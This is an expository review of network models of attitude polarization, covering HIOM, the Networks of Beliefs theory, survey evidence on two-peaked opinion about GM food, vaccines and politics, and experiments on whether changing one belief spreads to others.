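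Van der Maas's main criticism of his own model, HIOM, is that getting involved always makes people more extreme. Society needs people, such as judges, who pay close attention and stay neutral, but they can't exist in HIOM. He suggests letting each belief take a neutral value as well as yes and no, so that an attentive person could stay in the middle. Dalege and colleagues similarly concede, about their own theory, that people can knowingly tolerate some dissonance and that scientists train not to change their views on a scientific question just because those views clash with their values.

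He also suggests a much simpler model with only three positions, left, centre and right. *Polarisation in increasingly connected societies* has this form.

In this 2025 model, people at the extremes lose interest and return to the centre at a steady rate, so some centrists always remain. Polarization still increases as people become more connected, even though nobody in the model has a network of beliefs or any hysteresis. HIOM gives the same result, so that result alone is not evidence that people's beliefs form networks.

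### Three kinds of dissonance

HIOM assumes that people know what others think. The Networks of Beliefs theory drops that assumption. Each simulated person has personal beliefs, such as "vaccines are safe", and also social beliefs, which are guesses about what each friend thinks. Dalege and colleagues distinguish three kinds of dissonance:

- personal dissonance, when someone's own beliefs conflict with each other;
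- social dissonance, when their beliefs conflict with what they think their friends believe;
- external dissonance, when what they think their friends believe differs from what the friends actually believe.

In the theory, each kind of dissonance has its own consistency pressure, which represents how much attention a person gives to it. A personal belief responds to personal and social dissonance. A social belief, which is a person's guess about a friend's opinion, responds to social and external dissonance. Friends' real opinions can therefore influence a person's own beliefs only by first changing those guesses.

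To isolate the effect of personal attention, Dalege and colleagues gave each simulated person ten personal beliefs, all linked to one another at a strength of 0.4. Each belief could take the value −1, −0.66, −0.33, 0, 0.33, 0.66 or 1. Beliefs started at random with no outside influence, and the simulation updated every belief 100 times. The researchers compared a personal β of 0.5 with one of 2. They report running each condition 1,000 times, although a later passage mentions 100 runs. At 0.5, most people's average belief ended near zero, and the distribution had one central peak. At 2, most people ended near one extreme or the other and stayed there.

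Dalege and colleagues chose the link strengths so that beliefs would correlate at about 0.3 when β was 1, and then set β to 0.5 and to 2. The mean-field method, applied to their seven-step beliefs and update rule, puts the threshold between one peak and two at a β of about 1.25. Since 0.5 is well below that and 2 is well above it, the mathematics of a single mind predicts one peak at the low setting and two at the high setting.

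The results are less obvious when people can influence each other. Dalege and colleagues simulated 100 people in two communities of 50. Two people had a 40% chance of being friends if they were in the same community and a 1% chance if they weren't. Links between personal beliefs had a strength of 1 here instead of 0.4, so the same β produced more pressure. The researchers set each of the three kinds of attention to 0.5 or 2 and ran each of the eight combinations 100 times.

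| Where attention is high | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Moderate views, much the same mix in both communities |
| External only | Moderate views that differ between the communities |
| Personal, but not external | Extreme views on both sides within each community |
| Social, but not external | Extreme views on both sides within each community |
| Social and external | Everyone at the same extreme, or two communities at opposite extremes |

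When people attend mainly to their own consistency, their beliefs settle at one extreme or the other, depending on their random starting point. Friends have little influence, and neighbours end up disagreeing strongly. When people care about both fitting in with their friends and knowing what those friends really think, each community comes to agree internally. The two communities end up agreeing with each other about half the time, depending on small chance differences at the start.

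A survey of the whole population would find two peaks both when neighbours disagree and when communities oppose each other, so researchers would need to know who talks to whom to tell the two cases apart. The cases also call for different remedies. Dalege and colleagues suggest encouraging originality and nonconformity to prevent opposed communities. In their simulations, when people attend less to social dissonance, they end up with moderate views if they also attend little to personal dissonance, but with extreme views that differ from their neighbours' if they attend to it a lot.

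Personal consistency can keep people from following their group to an extreme. In another simulation, ten people first formed their beliefs alone and then joined a discussion. If they paid little attention to personal dissonance and a lot to social dissonance, the group moved together towards one extreme, even when members' guesses about each other were inaccurate. If they also paid a lot of attention to personal dissonance, the group moved together only when external attention was high. Dalege and colleagues conclude that reminding people of their core values before a discussion might keep a group from becoming extreme.

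They also simulated a minority of 10 people facing a majority of 20. The minority won only when the majority gave little attention to any kind of dissonance. This fits the persuasion paradox, since activists do best among inattentive people. In HIOM, however, the activists' conversations raise the majority's attention, while in this simulation each group's attention stays fixed. Dalege and colleagues say their theory could adopt from HIOM the idea that conversation raises attention.

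### Why multiplying beliefs matters

Whether a single simulated mind produces two peaks depends on how the model calculates dissonance, which it represents as energy. For two positively linked beliefs, the energy is minus the product of their values and the link strength. Dalege and colleagues compared this with five alternatives, based on the signed, absolute, squared, exponential or cosine distance between the beliefs. They raised β in a network of ten beliefs under each function, and only the product made the distribution increasingly two-peaked, as in their survey data on genetically modified food.

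Two beliefs are enough to show why. The table gives the energy of several pairs of belief values under the product and the squared distance, for a link of strength 1.

| Belief 1 | Belief 2 | Minus the product | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.44 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.45 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

Under the squared distance, any two matching beliefs are perfectly consistent, whether moderate or extreme, so more pressure brings the ten beliefs closer together but doesn't push them away from the middle. Under the product, two beliefs that match at 1 have much lower energy than two that match at 0.33. Even a mismatched pair, 1 and 0.33, has lower energy than a pair matched at 0.33, so the product must measure something besides agreement.

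A line of algebra shows what that is. For any two beliefs,

−b₁b₂ = ½(b₁ − b₂)² − ½b₁² − ½b₂²

The first term on the right penalizes disagreement, and the other two reward each belief's distance from zero. In the ten-belief network, every belief has nine links of strength 0.4, so the total reward for one belief is 1.8b², which is 1.8 at either end of the scale but only 0.2 at 0.33. Raising β increases both this reward and the pressure to agree.

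In the original Ising version, each belief is either +1 or −1, so b² is always 1 and the reward is the same for every combination. The product and the squared distance then lead to the same probabilities. For yes-or-no beliefs, the split does follow from consistency, because ten such beliefs can agree only by being all positive or all negative. Graded beliefs can also agree in the middle, so they need the extra reward to produce two peaks. Waldorp and colleagues found that graded beliefs show a similar transition, but this doesn't remove the difficulty, because their model also multiplies beliefs.

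Dalege and colleagues defend the product by arguing that an extreme belief is less ambiguous and so probably serves the need for consistency better. This is plausible for some attitudes. Someone who rates a politician at the midpoint of a scale may have strong feelings in both directions and find that conflict uncomfortable. But a person who thinks a vaccine is fairly safe and fairly effective has no conflict to resolve. The argument is even weaker for credences. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance to each of two related events may have a clear view, and moving both to 0% or 100% would make the forecasts less accurate without making them more consistent.

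If ambiguity itself makes people uncomfortable, they should also prefer extreme positions on unrelated beliefs. Under the product, the reward for holding an extreme belief is zero if the belief has no links and large if it has many strong ones. An experiment could therefore distinguish the two ideas by having people pay more attention to isolated questions and to closely linked ones, then comparing how extreme their views become on each.

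When beliefs are graded, the split is largely built in. Dalege and colleagues chose the product partly because it reproduces the two peaks in their survey, so those peaks can't also count as a successful prediction of the theory. They didn't invent the product to fit the data, though. Earlier models of belief change also multiplied beliefs, including one that Shultz and Lepper published in 1996. But their comparison of the product with the squared distance supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. Adding a separate preference for extreme positions to the squared distance gives exactly the same energy as the product, so the comparison suggests that something must push graded beliefs towards the extremes, but doesn't show that the push comes from a need for consistency.

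Schweighofer, Schweitzer and Garcia (2019) reject the plain product for similar reasons in *A Weighted Balance Model of Opinion Hyperpolarization*, which extends Heider's theory to attitudes of different strengths. They object that, under the product rule, two people who both support a policy with a strength of 0.5 should like each other with a strength of only 0.25. They take the square root of the product instead, which gives 0.5. In the simplest version of their formula, two such people have no reason to become more extreme. Their model can still produce two opposed camps because people who dislike each other move apart, and the single-mind simulations leave out this conflict between people.

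### When the two peaks blur, and when other causes replace them

The simulations of a single mind so far have used only positive links. Negative links can allow moderate beliefs even under the product. Consider three beliefs about a drug: "it is powerful", "it will work" and "I should take it". The first supports the second and the second supports the third, but the first also counts against the third, since powerful drugs tend to have side effects. The review *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026) treats unbalanced triangles like this one as a way to represent dissonance. If someone fully accepts the first two beliefs and the links are equally strong, the two pulls on the third cancel, and every position on it from −1 to 1 has the same energy.

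*Opinion polarization in human communities can emerge as a natural consequence* (2022) describes a simulation in which news circulates among people whose most central beliefs are harder to change than their other beliefs. The stronger this resistance was, the more people still had attitudes near zero after a moderate amount of news.

People probably differ in attention too. Dalege and colleagues simulated 2,000 people with 50 linked beliefs each and drew each person's β from a distribution in which low values are the most common. If the links have a strength of 0.4, the mean-field threshold for a network this large is a β of about 0.23. In the three populations they tried, 63%, 32% and 10% of people would be above it. The two populations with fewer attentive people came closest to real answers about left–right politics and the European Union in four European countries, which have a large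 peak in the middle and small ones at the ends. The model produces that pattern only if most people care little whether their views on the subject are consistent, which the researchers say they have yet to check. They also cite an earlier explanation of the same data, in which people move towards the average, listen mainly to those who resemble them, and sometimes reject those who don't.

Different outside influences can produce camps without any hysteresis. Dalege and colleagues simulated the growing division between American Democrats and Republicans with two clusters of 15 people. The outside influence on beliefs was −0.5 in one cluster and +0.5 in the other, a difference they suggested might represent living in the country and in the city. Over five steps, they raised all three kinds of attention from 0.25 to 1.5. With few or no friendships between the clusters, the clusters always ended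 at opposite extremes. With a 10% chance of friendship between members of different clusters, half the runs ended in opposed camps and half in agreement. At 35%, the same rate as within each cluster, everyone always agreed.

The links between beliefs amplified a small difference in outside influence. At the highest level of attention, an unlinked belief with an outside influence of +0.5 would average only about 0.17 on the scale from −1 to 1. But outside influence determined each camp's direction, so the simulated voters differ partly because their circumstances do. In HIOM, the camps persist after all differences in information have gone. Giving both sides the same evidence and waiting would help distinguish these cases in real people, although the HIOM camps and the simulated voters could both be slow to respond.

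People may also disagree about which beliefs go together. The simulation in *From cognitive coherence to political polarization* (2026) takes both its starting opinions and its patterns of links between beliefs from the European Social Survey, so different people have different ideas of what counts as consistent. Opinions polarized when people tried hard to be coherent, and especially when their belief systems differed in structure. This supports the general claim that pressure for consistency can divide a population, but the cause is different from that in the ten-belief network, where otherwise identical minds end up on opposite sides because of small differences at the start. Here, the same argument can reasonably push two people in different directions because their beliefs are linked differently.

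The meaning of β is also open to dispute. HIOM and the Networks of Beliefs theory both assume that involvement lowers the "temperature" of a person's beliefs, which makes them less random and more consistent. *Equilibrium and dynamics of a three-state opinion model* (2026) instead uses temperature to represent agitation in society and emotional arousal in the individual, so agitated people have more random beliefs. A heated public argument would then push opinion towards disorder instead of two camps. Both assumptions could be true if calm attention and emotional arousal have opposite effects, but a survey question about how much someone cares might measure either one.

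Camps can also form without linked beliefs. Dubovskaya, O'Sullivan and Quayle (2026), in *Opinion polarization from compression-based decision making*, simulated 1,000 people who each hold one opinion between 0 and 1. When two people meet, the first copies the second's opinion if that would increase the variety of opinion among the people whose views are closest to the first's, relative to the variety in the whole population. The rule represents the wish to stand out within one's group and the wish to live in a society that is easy to understand. Distinct clusters formed when each person's group was of moderate size, roughly the 100 to 200 people with whom someone can keep up a relationship. With smaller groups, opinion fragmented, and with larger ones, no clear clusters formed. People kept adjusting their opinions after the clusters had formed.

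Van der Maas points out that most opinion data fit all models of this kind, so the data rarely help researchers choose between the models. A simulation that ends in two camps is therefore weak evidence for the mechanism its designers put in.

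## Surveys of the public: do people who care more split into two peaks?

If the models are right, opinion on a subject should have one moderate peak among people who care little about it and two extreme peaks among people who care a lot. Researchers have found this pattern in surveys about genetically modified food and COVID-19 vaccines, but not in surveys about left–right politics or the European Union. Even the favourable results can be explained without pressure for consistency.

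### Measuring peaks on a survey scale

Surveys usually ask for answers on a short scale, such as 1 to 7, and it is surprisingly hard to say whether such answers have two peaks. Guo, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Disentangling the Three Facets of Mass Ideological Polarization*, list the usual measures, which include the variance, the share of people with extreme views and the bimodality coefficient. The last of these is

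(skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

Skewness measures how lopsided the answers are, and kurtosis is high when a few answers lie far from the rest. Analysts often take a coefficient above 5/9 (about 0.556) as a sign of two peaks, because a perfectly even spread on a continuous scale has a coefficient of 5/9. The table gives the variance and the coefficient for five invented sets of answers.

| Pattern | Per cent choosing 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Variance | Bimodality coefficient |
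|---|---|---|---|
| One central peak | 2, 8, 22, 36, 22, 8, 2 | 1.44 | 0.33 |
| Flat | 14.3 for each answer | 4.00 | 0.57 |
| Two peaks | 10, 25, 12, 6, 12, 25, 10 | 4.04 | 0.67 |
| One peak at the end | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 15, 70 | 1.09 | 0.76 |
| Large centre, small peaks at both ends | 12, 3, 10, 50, 10, 3, 12 | 2.60 | 0.33 |

The variance barely distinguishes a flat distribution from one with two peaks. The coefficient is highest for answers with a single peak at one end, and it is the same for the first and last rows, although the last has extreme groups on both sides. The last row resembles European answers about left–right politics, so a researcher who relied on the coefficient could miss the extreme groups in those answers.

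Looking directly for a dip between two peaks is also a problem, because the result depends on sample size. Suppose 15% of people choose one answer and 13% choose the next. With 500 respondents, that two-point gap is less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance. With 10,000, it is nearly four standard errors, so a statistical test will detect a dip even though it is too small to matter.

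The middle of the scale is also ambiguous. People may choose 4 because they have weighed both sides or because they have never thought about the question. The ordinary Ising model cannot represent either kind of person. *Inverse generalised spin models of answers to questionnaires* (2026) discusses an extension, the Blume–Emery–Griffiths model, which allows for neutral answers and for a tendency to choose extreme ones. That tendency matters for the first survey test of the theory.

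### Genetically modified food

Dalege and colleagues tested the Networks of Beliefs theory in May 2022 on 973 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About 60% had a college degree. Participants answered questions on seven-point scales about the safety of genetically modified food and about related moral and political beliefs. They also rated how important it was to them that their beliefs on the subject did not conflict, which the researchers used to measure attention to personal dissonance. They then read a quotation from a US National Academies report, which said there was no evidence that genetically modified food on the market was harmful, and answered the safety questions again.

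The researchers averaged each person's beliefs and compared people who rated consistency as more and less important. The averages were more two-peaked among those who rated it more important, as the theory predicts. These people also changed their beliefs less after reading the quotation, which fits the prediction that strong consistency pressure makes attitudes stable.

The evidence for the two peaks is a pair of graphs, without a formal test, and the researchers did not preregister how they would divide the participants or combine their beliefs. A bigger problem is that both the beliefs and the importance ratings come from seven-point scales labeled only at the ends, and some people tend to choose the ends of any scale. They would rate consistency as extremely important and genetically modified food as extremely safe or extremely dangerous. This habit alone would put more people at the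 two extremes in the high-importance group, even without any links between beliefs. Researchers could check for it by counting how often each person chooses the ends of the scale on unrelated questions.

People also weren't randomly assigned to care about consistency. Those who already hold a firm view may value consistency because it is easy for them, so extreme beliefs would cause the high consistency ratings. Their smaller response to the quotation also has ordinary explanations. Someone who has read a lot about genetically modified food learns less from one more sentence than someone who has read nothing, and a person already at the top of the scale can't move higher.

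The theory also predicts that people who attend to dissonance will have less of it. In the survey, people who gave more importance to consistency did have less dissonance among their beliefs, with a standardized coefficient of −0.21. But the researchers calculated dissonance with the product formula, which tends to give extreme beliefs lower scores, so the coefficient would also be negative if people who value consistency simply had more extreme beliefs. People with more calculated dissonance also reported feeling more conflict about the subject (a coefficient of 0.42), but this result has the same problem. Their beliefs may have conflicted, or they may have been near the middle of the scale, where people tend to describe their feelings as mixed.

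A second survey avoided this problem for one kind of dissonance. In late 2022, Dalege and colleagues questioned 669 people from a probability sample of the US population about genetically modified food, flu vaccination and climate change. Each participant named a friend, who reported their own views. The researchers measured external dissonance as the difference between what a participant thought the friend believed and what the friend did believe, so extreme views did not automatically lower the score. Dissonance was only slightly lower among people who cared more about knowing the friend's view (−0.06). It was more clearly lower among those who discussed the subject with the friend more often (−0.24), as one would expect if people learn their friends' opinions by talking to them.

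People who cared more about knowing the friend's view, or discussed the subject more, also had slightly more extreme beliefs, with a coefficient of 0.08 in each case. This measures how far people were from the middle, so it does not show that they formed two groups. People with strong opinions may also talk about them more.

### Political orientation, the European Union and COVID-19 vaccines

In a much larger test, Hoffstadt and colleagues analysed five representative surveys that others had conducted in 79 countries over eight years. The surveys covered general political orientation and attitudes towards the European Union and COVID-19 vaccines. Hoffstadt and colleagues set criteria for classifying how divided opinion was, and introduced a way of detecting peaks that suits ordered answer options and large samples, where the problems described above are most serious.

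More involved people tended to have more extreme attitudes. The predictions of van der Maas's model, HIOM, also held in the data on COVID-19 vaccines. For political orientation and general attitudes towards the EU, however, involvement either had no effect or was associated with patterns that contradict the model. Van der Maas co-wrote the study, so the unfavourable results do not come from critics of the model.

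The link between involvement and extremity is weaker evidence for HIOM than it may seem, because extreme opinions can all lie on one side. In HIOM, if a person's information leans clearly one way (0.3 on the model's scale), raising their attention from 0 to 1 moves their opinion from 0.44 to 0.91 and leaves no stable position on the other side. A population of such people would become more extreme without splitting into two groups. Many other theories also predict that people who care about a subject have stronger opinions on it, so the result doesn't favour HIOM over them.

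For the same reason, the lack of a second peak does not always count against HIOM. If the most involved people all hold the same extreme view, their information may all favor that view. Highly involved people who still cluster in the middle do count against the model, and van der Maas himself pointed out this weakness.

"Involvement" can also mean several things. The survey on genetically modified food measured how much people valued consistency, while general surveys more often measure how interested they are in politics. Someone may follow politics closely because they enjoy the contest, or because their job requires it, without caring whether their own views are consistent. Hoffstadt and colleagues discuss what their results imply for measuring involvement. If general surveys measure it badly, both the null results on politics and the success on vaccines are weaker evidence about the theory.

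### Do strong attitudes have denser networks?

Other research tests the links between beliefs more directly. According to the connectivity hypothesis, strong attitudes (those that last and affect behaviour) come from networks with many strong links. The prediction of two peaks depends on this idea, because opinion splits only if the combined pull of the links is strong enough.

*A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength* (Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues, 2017) tested the hypothesis with interviews of 18,795 Americans before the nine presidential elections from 1980 to 2012. People said whether a candidate was, for example, honest or knowledgeable, and whether he had ever made them feel hopeful, proud, angry or afraid. For each election, the researchers divided respondents into three groups by their interest in the campaign and estimated a network of each group's attitude to each of the two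 main candidates, which gave 54 networks. They measured density by average path length. A link's length is the inverse of its strength, so a link of strength 0.5 has a length of 2, and beliefs in a densely linked network are a short distance apart.

| Interest in the campaign | Average path length |
|---|---|
| Low | 2.44 |
| Intermediate | 2.07 |
| High | 1.80 |

Groups that were more interested had denser networks, as the hypothesis predicts. Groups with denser networks also had more stable attitudes, meaning that their ratings of a candidate before and after the election agreed more closely, and their attitudes predicted their votes better. Path length, which is shorter in denser networks, had a correlation of −0.66 with stability and −0.71 with predictive strength.

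A second analysis looked at voting alone. Dalege and colleagues chose ten similar beliefs and feelings at each election and estimated 20 networks, one for each main candidate, from the answers of 16,988 people. The shorter a network's path length, the better the total of the ten answers predicted the vote (a correlation of −0.95). Within each network, beliefs more closely connected to the others tended to be better individual predictors of the vote (a correlation of 0.70). The researchers used this pattern to forecast how strongly each belief would relate to the vote in one election, using data from the others. Their typical error was 0.06, compared with 0.09 when they used that belief's average from the other elections.

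These are strong relationships, but some of them would appear even if the beliefs did not influence one another. Suppose each of the ten answers reflects the same underlying opinion of the candidate plus random error, and this opinion correlates at 0.8 with the vote. If the answers correlate with each other at 0.3, their total will correlate with the vote at 0.72. If they correlate with each other at 0.6, the figure rises to 0.77, because the errors matter less. The networks in the voting analysis consisted of plain correlations between answers, so the second case would count as the denser network. A correlation of −0.95 means that the 20 networks lie close to a straight line, but it doesn't measure how steep the line is, so a modest effect like this one could produce it. *Inverse generalised spin models of answers to questionnaires* argues that network methods in general can recover meaningful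 structure even from data produced by a common cause.

Comparing groups can also mislead. If the interested group contains firm supporters of both candidates while the uninterested group is mostly lukewarm, answers will correlate more strongly in the interested group, because people who like a candidate will give him good marks on everything and people who dislike him will give him bad marks. A two-peaked group therefore looks densely linked regardless of how strongly each member's beliefs influence one another, so the density can't explain the two peaks. Dalege and colleagues report that their results held when they controlled for differences in variance, which makes this explanation less likely for their data. They also acknowledge that a network estimated from a group may not describe any individual in it.

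Bentall, Zavlis and colleagues (2025), in *The structure of mass political belief systems*, reduced the problem by analysing people on each side separately. They asked 2,058 British adults to place themselves on a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right) and to give their views on 18 issues, including the death penalty, immigration, gay rights and Brexit. They estimated separate networks for the left (1 to 3), the centre (4 to 7) and the right (8 to 10). The total strength of the links was 8.25 on the left, 8.97 on the right and 7.38 in the centre. The left and right each differed significantly from the centre but not from each other, including in random samples of equal size. Mixing opposed supporters can't explain the stronger links on the left and right, since few people in either group would belong to the other camp.

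This fits the theory well, because two groups with mostly opposite opinions had similarly dense networks. But self-placements on the left–right scale were approximately normally distributed, with one peak. People at the ends of the scale had denser networks, but there were too few of them to form separate peaks.

Anger about an issue also goes with denser networks. In 2019 the International Social Survey Programme asked Americans how angry they were about differences in wealth, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average link between 22 beliefs and judgements about inequality was about 0.06 for people who were not angry at all and 0.13 for the angriest. This counts against the idea, in a rival model of opinion, that emotional arousal makes a person's beliefs more random, although lasting anger about an issue may differ from brief agitation. Many of the stronger links among angry people were negative.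 For example, those who thought race mattered a great deal for success tended to think that parents' education mattered less. Strong positive and negative links don't necessarily push every belief towards the same extreme, so a denser network doesn't always predict two camps.

Comparisons between countries support the theory less. Guo and colleagues used surveys from 2017 to 2023 in 78 societies to measure how widely opinions spread and, separately, how closely beliefs on different issues go together. More modernized societies had stronger links between beliefs but less disagreement, whereas the simplest version of the theory predicts more extreme opinions where links are stronger. The comparison is indirect, because a country's average can hide what happens among its most involved citizens, and people in richer countries may agree on more questions for economic reasons.

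Researchers sometimes assume the connectivity hypothesis when they interpret such comparisons. In *Utilizing a psychological network approach to improve insights into science attitudes*, Chambon and Rutjens analysed scepticism about science in 23 countries and found denser networks in Western, rich and democratic countries than elsewhere. They infer that attitudes in those countries are presumably more stable and harder to change. The American election data support that inference for attitudes toward candidates, but it is untested for attitudes toward science because nobody measured stability in the 23 countries.

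### Why political orientation might differ from vaccines

One explanation for the mixed record is that a broad question combines several separate attitudes. A person's place on the left–right scale might reflect views on taxes, immigration, religion and crime, each with its own network. Involved people could hold extreme views on every issue and still land near the middle of the scale, if some of those views were on the left and others on the right.

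Suppose half of the population is at +1 and half at −1 on each of two topics, and a person's overall position is the average. If the topics are unrelated, a quarter of people average +1, a quarter average −1, and half average 0. Overall opinion then has its highest peak in the centre, even though opinion on each topic has two peaks. With four unrelated topics, only about 6% of people are at each extreme. If two topics correlate at r, the share at each extreme is (1 + r)/4 and the share in the middle is (1 − r)/2, so the middle is the highest peak when r is below 1/3.

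The correlations between political beliefs are often lower than that. *Not Your Mama's Ideology (But Close)* notes in its analysis of 13 issues that individual beliefs correlate only weakly in Europe. Bentall and colleagues cite a study of 99 countries in which social conservatism and support for free markets were more often negatively than positively correlated, though usually only slightly. Attitudes to science may not all go together either. In the networks that Chambon and Rutjens estimated, scepticism about vaccines, genetically modified food and evolution were positively linked, but scepticism about climate change was not part of that group.

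This explanation differs from the simulation of European answers by Dalege and colleagues, which put all 50 beliefs in one network and relied on most people paying little attention. If low attention were the main cause of the central peak, people who pay a lot of attention should show two peaks. Hoffstadt and colleagues compared survey respondents by involvement, and the peaks did not appear as predicted for these two subjects. Either the surveys' measures of involvement do not capture attention to consistency, or the central peak has another main cause.

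Averaging over separate networks avoids that objection. It can hide a second peak, so it fits the cases in which involvement had no effect. But involved people should still be more spread out than uninvolved people, because an average of extreme positions varies more than an average of moderate ones. Any result in which involvement brought people closer to the centre would contradict both this account and HIOM.

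The other explanation is that pressure for consistency divides opinion only on certain issues. Vaccination against COVID-19 differs from political orientation in ways that might matter. Nearly every adult had to decide whether to be vaccinated, within a short period and during a public argument. People also had to act on their decision, and someone who has had the injection has a reason to believe that it was safe. Since behaviour is part of an attitude network, a yes-or-no act could pull a person's beliefs towards one side. The act would also produce two groups even if none of people's beliefs influenced each other, because those who had refused the vaccine would answer questions about it differently from those who had accepted it.

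Genetically modified food is also a fairly specific subject, but few people have to make a public decision about it. The two peaks in opinion on it therefore fit the averaging explanation better than the idea that two peaks require a forced choice. The evidence on genetically modified food is weak for the reasons given above, though, and with only four subjects to compare, almost any difference between them could explain the pattern.

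A single survey could separate the two explanations by asking the same people about their general political orientation and a dozen specific issues, and measuring their involvement in each issue. If averaging is the reason, the opinions of highly involved people should form two peaks on nearly every specific issue where the evidence is balanced, and the peaks should fade as researchers combine weakly correlated issues. If the theory holds only for some issues, involved people should also be moderate on some of the specific issues.

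## Experiments on changing one belief in a network

Experiments can show whether caring about a subject makes people's views extreme or whether people with extreme views come to care about it, because the researchers decide who thinks harder or who reads an argument. Surveys cannot separate these two explanations. The network models predict that thinking about a subject will move attitudes away from the middle, and that changing one belief will also move the beliefs linked to it. Experiments give some support to the first prediction, but the second has mostly failed when the beliefs concern different issues.

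### Thinking and reading

In the 1970s the social psychologist Abraham Tesser studied how "mere thought" affects attitudes. In one experiment, people heard a recording of a partner who came across as either likeable or unpleasant. Some then spent a few minutes thinking about the partner, while others did a distracting task. Those who had thought about the partner rated the likeable one more favourably and the unpleasant one less favourably than the distracted group did, although they had learned nothing new. Tesser's explanation is close to a network model. He proposed that as people think, they come up with more beliefs that fit their first impression and reinterpret those that do not.

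Shelly Chaiken and Suzanne Yates reported in 1985 that thinking about an issue made attitudes more extreme mainly among people whose feelings about it already matched their beliefs. In the models, this could mean that those people had stronger links, since extra attention has little effect when links are weak.

In a later test of Latané and Nowak's theory, college students rated social issues before and after thinking about them, reading mixed information about them, or both. Reading made their attitudes more extreme, particularly on issues they had initially cared little about, but thinking alone did not. There was little sign that the students mainly noticed, remembered or accepted arguments for their own side, which is the usual explanation of why mixed information drives people apart. Students also tended to come to care more about the issues on which their attitudes became more extreme,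 as the theory predicts.

The failure of thinking alone is a problem for models in which attention directly raises the consistency pressure, β. Perhaps attention matters only when a person has enough beliefs to make consistent. Suppose βω is 0.08 and hard thinking doubles it to 0.16. With ten equally linked beliefs, this crosses the threshold of 0.091 and the attitude has two peaks, but with four the threshold is 0.203 and the attitude keeps its single peak. Students who knew little about an issue may therefore have needed to read about it first. This is a guess made after the result, and testing it would require counting people's beliefs before and after they read.

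Neither experiment shows that thinking splits a group in two. Tesser's participants shifted their attitudes in whichever direction the recording had suggested, and the students' attitudes could have become more extreme on only one side.

### Does a change spread?

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse distinguished static constraint, where a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinions on others, from dynamic constraint, where changing one opinion makes the person change others. Network models depend on dynamic constraint and predict how strong it should be.

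In the Ising model, a small push that moves one belief eventually moves each of the others by a fraction of that amount. The fraction equals the correlation between the two beliefs within that person over time. In the network of ten equally linked beliefs, the fraction is 8% when βω is 0.05, 23% at the threshold where the attitude splits, and 85% when βω is 0.2. These figures assume that the person's beliefs have had time to settle. If someone is already entrenched at one extreme with βω at 0.2, each other belief at first moves only about 3% as much as the pushed one, because the remaining beliefs hold one another in place. The pushed belief itself also moves only about an eighth as much as an unlinked belief would.

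In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) randomly assigned people to read one of four newspaper opinion pieces or none. The pieces argued for libertarian positions on transport funding, a flat tax, veterans' health care and the financial industry. All four criticized government waste or interference, so a reader who applied that criticism generally would also have shifted on the other three issues. They ran the experiment on two online samples of the public, recruited through Mechanical Turk and the survey marketplace Lucid, and on a sample of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and finance workers. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

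| Sample | People | Effect on the issue discussed | Effect on the other issues | Average correlation between issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 3,001 | 0.42 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| Professionals | 2,181 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Lucid | 2,524 | 0.245 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

The pieces clearly changed opinion on the issues they discussed, and an effect was still present in follow-up interviews a month later. Opinion on the other issues hardly changed at either time. Across all three samples, the effect on the other issues was 1.4% of the effect on the issue discussed, with a 95% confidence interval from −8% to 6%. The upper limit is well below the 23% expected of a ten-belief network at its threshold, so the four issues do not seem to belong to a single network strong enough to split opinion.

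Coppock and Green also conclude that professionals do not spontaneously adjust one opinion when another changes, even though their opinions fit together better than the public's. The evidence for this is weaker. If links inside each person's mind produced the professionals' correlation of 0.22, their opinions on the other issues should have moved about 22% as much as their opinions on the issue discussed. The estimate was 6.4%, with a confidence interval from −26% to 26%, which includes both no spillover and the full predicted amount. The public's correlations are so low that the model predicts almost no spillover for them anyway.

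Two further studies used more closely related beliefs. In one, Coppock and Green asked people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For a random half, the question specified employers with deeply held religious convictions. That half agreed more, by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale and 0.41 in a replication. Their answers about same-sex marriage and school prayer did not shift consistently in the same direction. However, the added words change what the question asks, so people may have answered differently without changing any belief.

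The other study used a graph of income inequality, drawn so that the rise looked either steep or slight. The steep version made people 26 percentage points more likely to say that inequality had increased, and 23 points more likely in a replication. It lowered their belief that the economic system is fair by 0.18 standard deviations, and by 0.07 in the replication. Neither fall is statistically significant, and Coppock and Green treat both as close to zero, but both are in the predicted direction. Their precision-weighted average is about 0.10 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.056. Since the graph moved the belief about inequality by about half a standard deviation, the belief about fairness would have moved roughly a fifth as much. The study therefore doesn't rule out a modest link between these two clearly related beliefs.

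*Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* (Keskintürk, 2025) reused the inequality graph, along with an animation about social mobility, in a study of 2,414 Americans. Each treatment changed beliefs about its own subject but not about the other. Some participants also read that experts think inequality and mobility may be linked. In these groups, beliefs about the untreated subject moved in the expected direction, but the estimates were very imprecise and not significant. Keskintürk decided not to submit the study to a journal and mentions at least a dozen researchers who have looked for dynamic constraint, usually with mixed or negative results that stayed unpublished. If that account is right, published studies probably make spillover look more common than it is.

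The best evidence for spillover comes from Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*. They estimated a network of political attitudes from a first survey and preregistered predictions of which other attitudes would move, and how far, if they changed one. They then tried to shift attitudes towards terrorism, crime or banking in two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each. Other attitudes changed too, and those closer to the targeted one in the network typically changed more. In an interview with Grossmann (2022), *How we connect our political beliefs*, Brandt describes these secondary changes as small. Coppock and Green averaged over near and distant issues, which could easily hide an effect confined to near neighbours.

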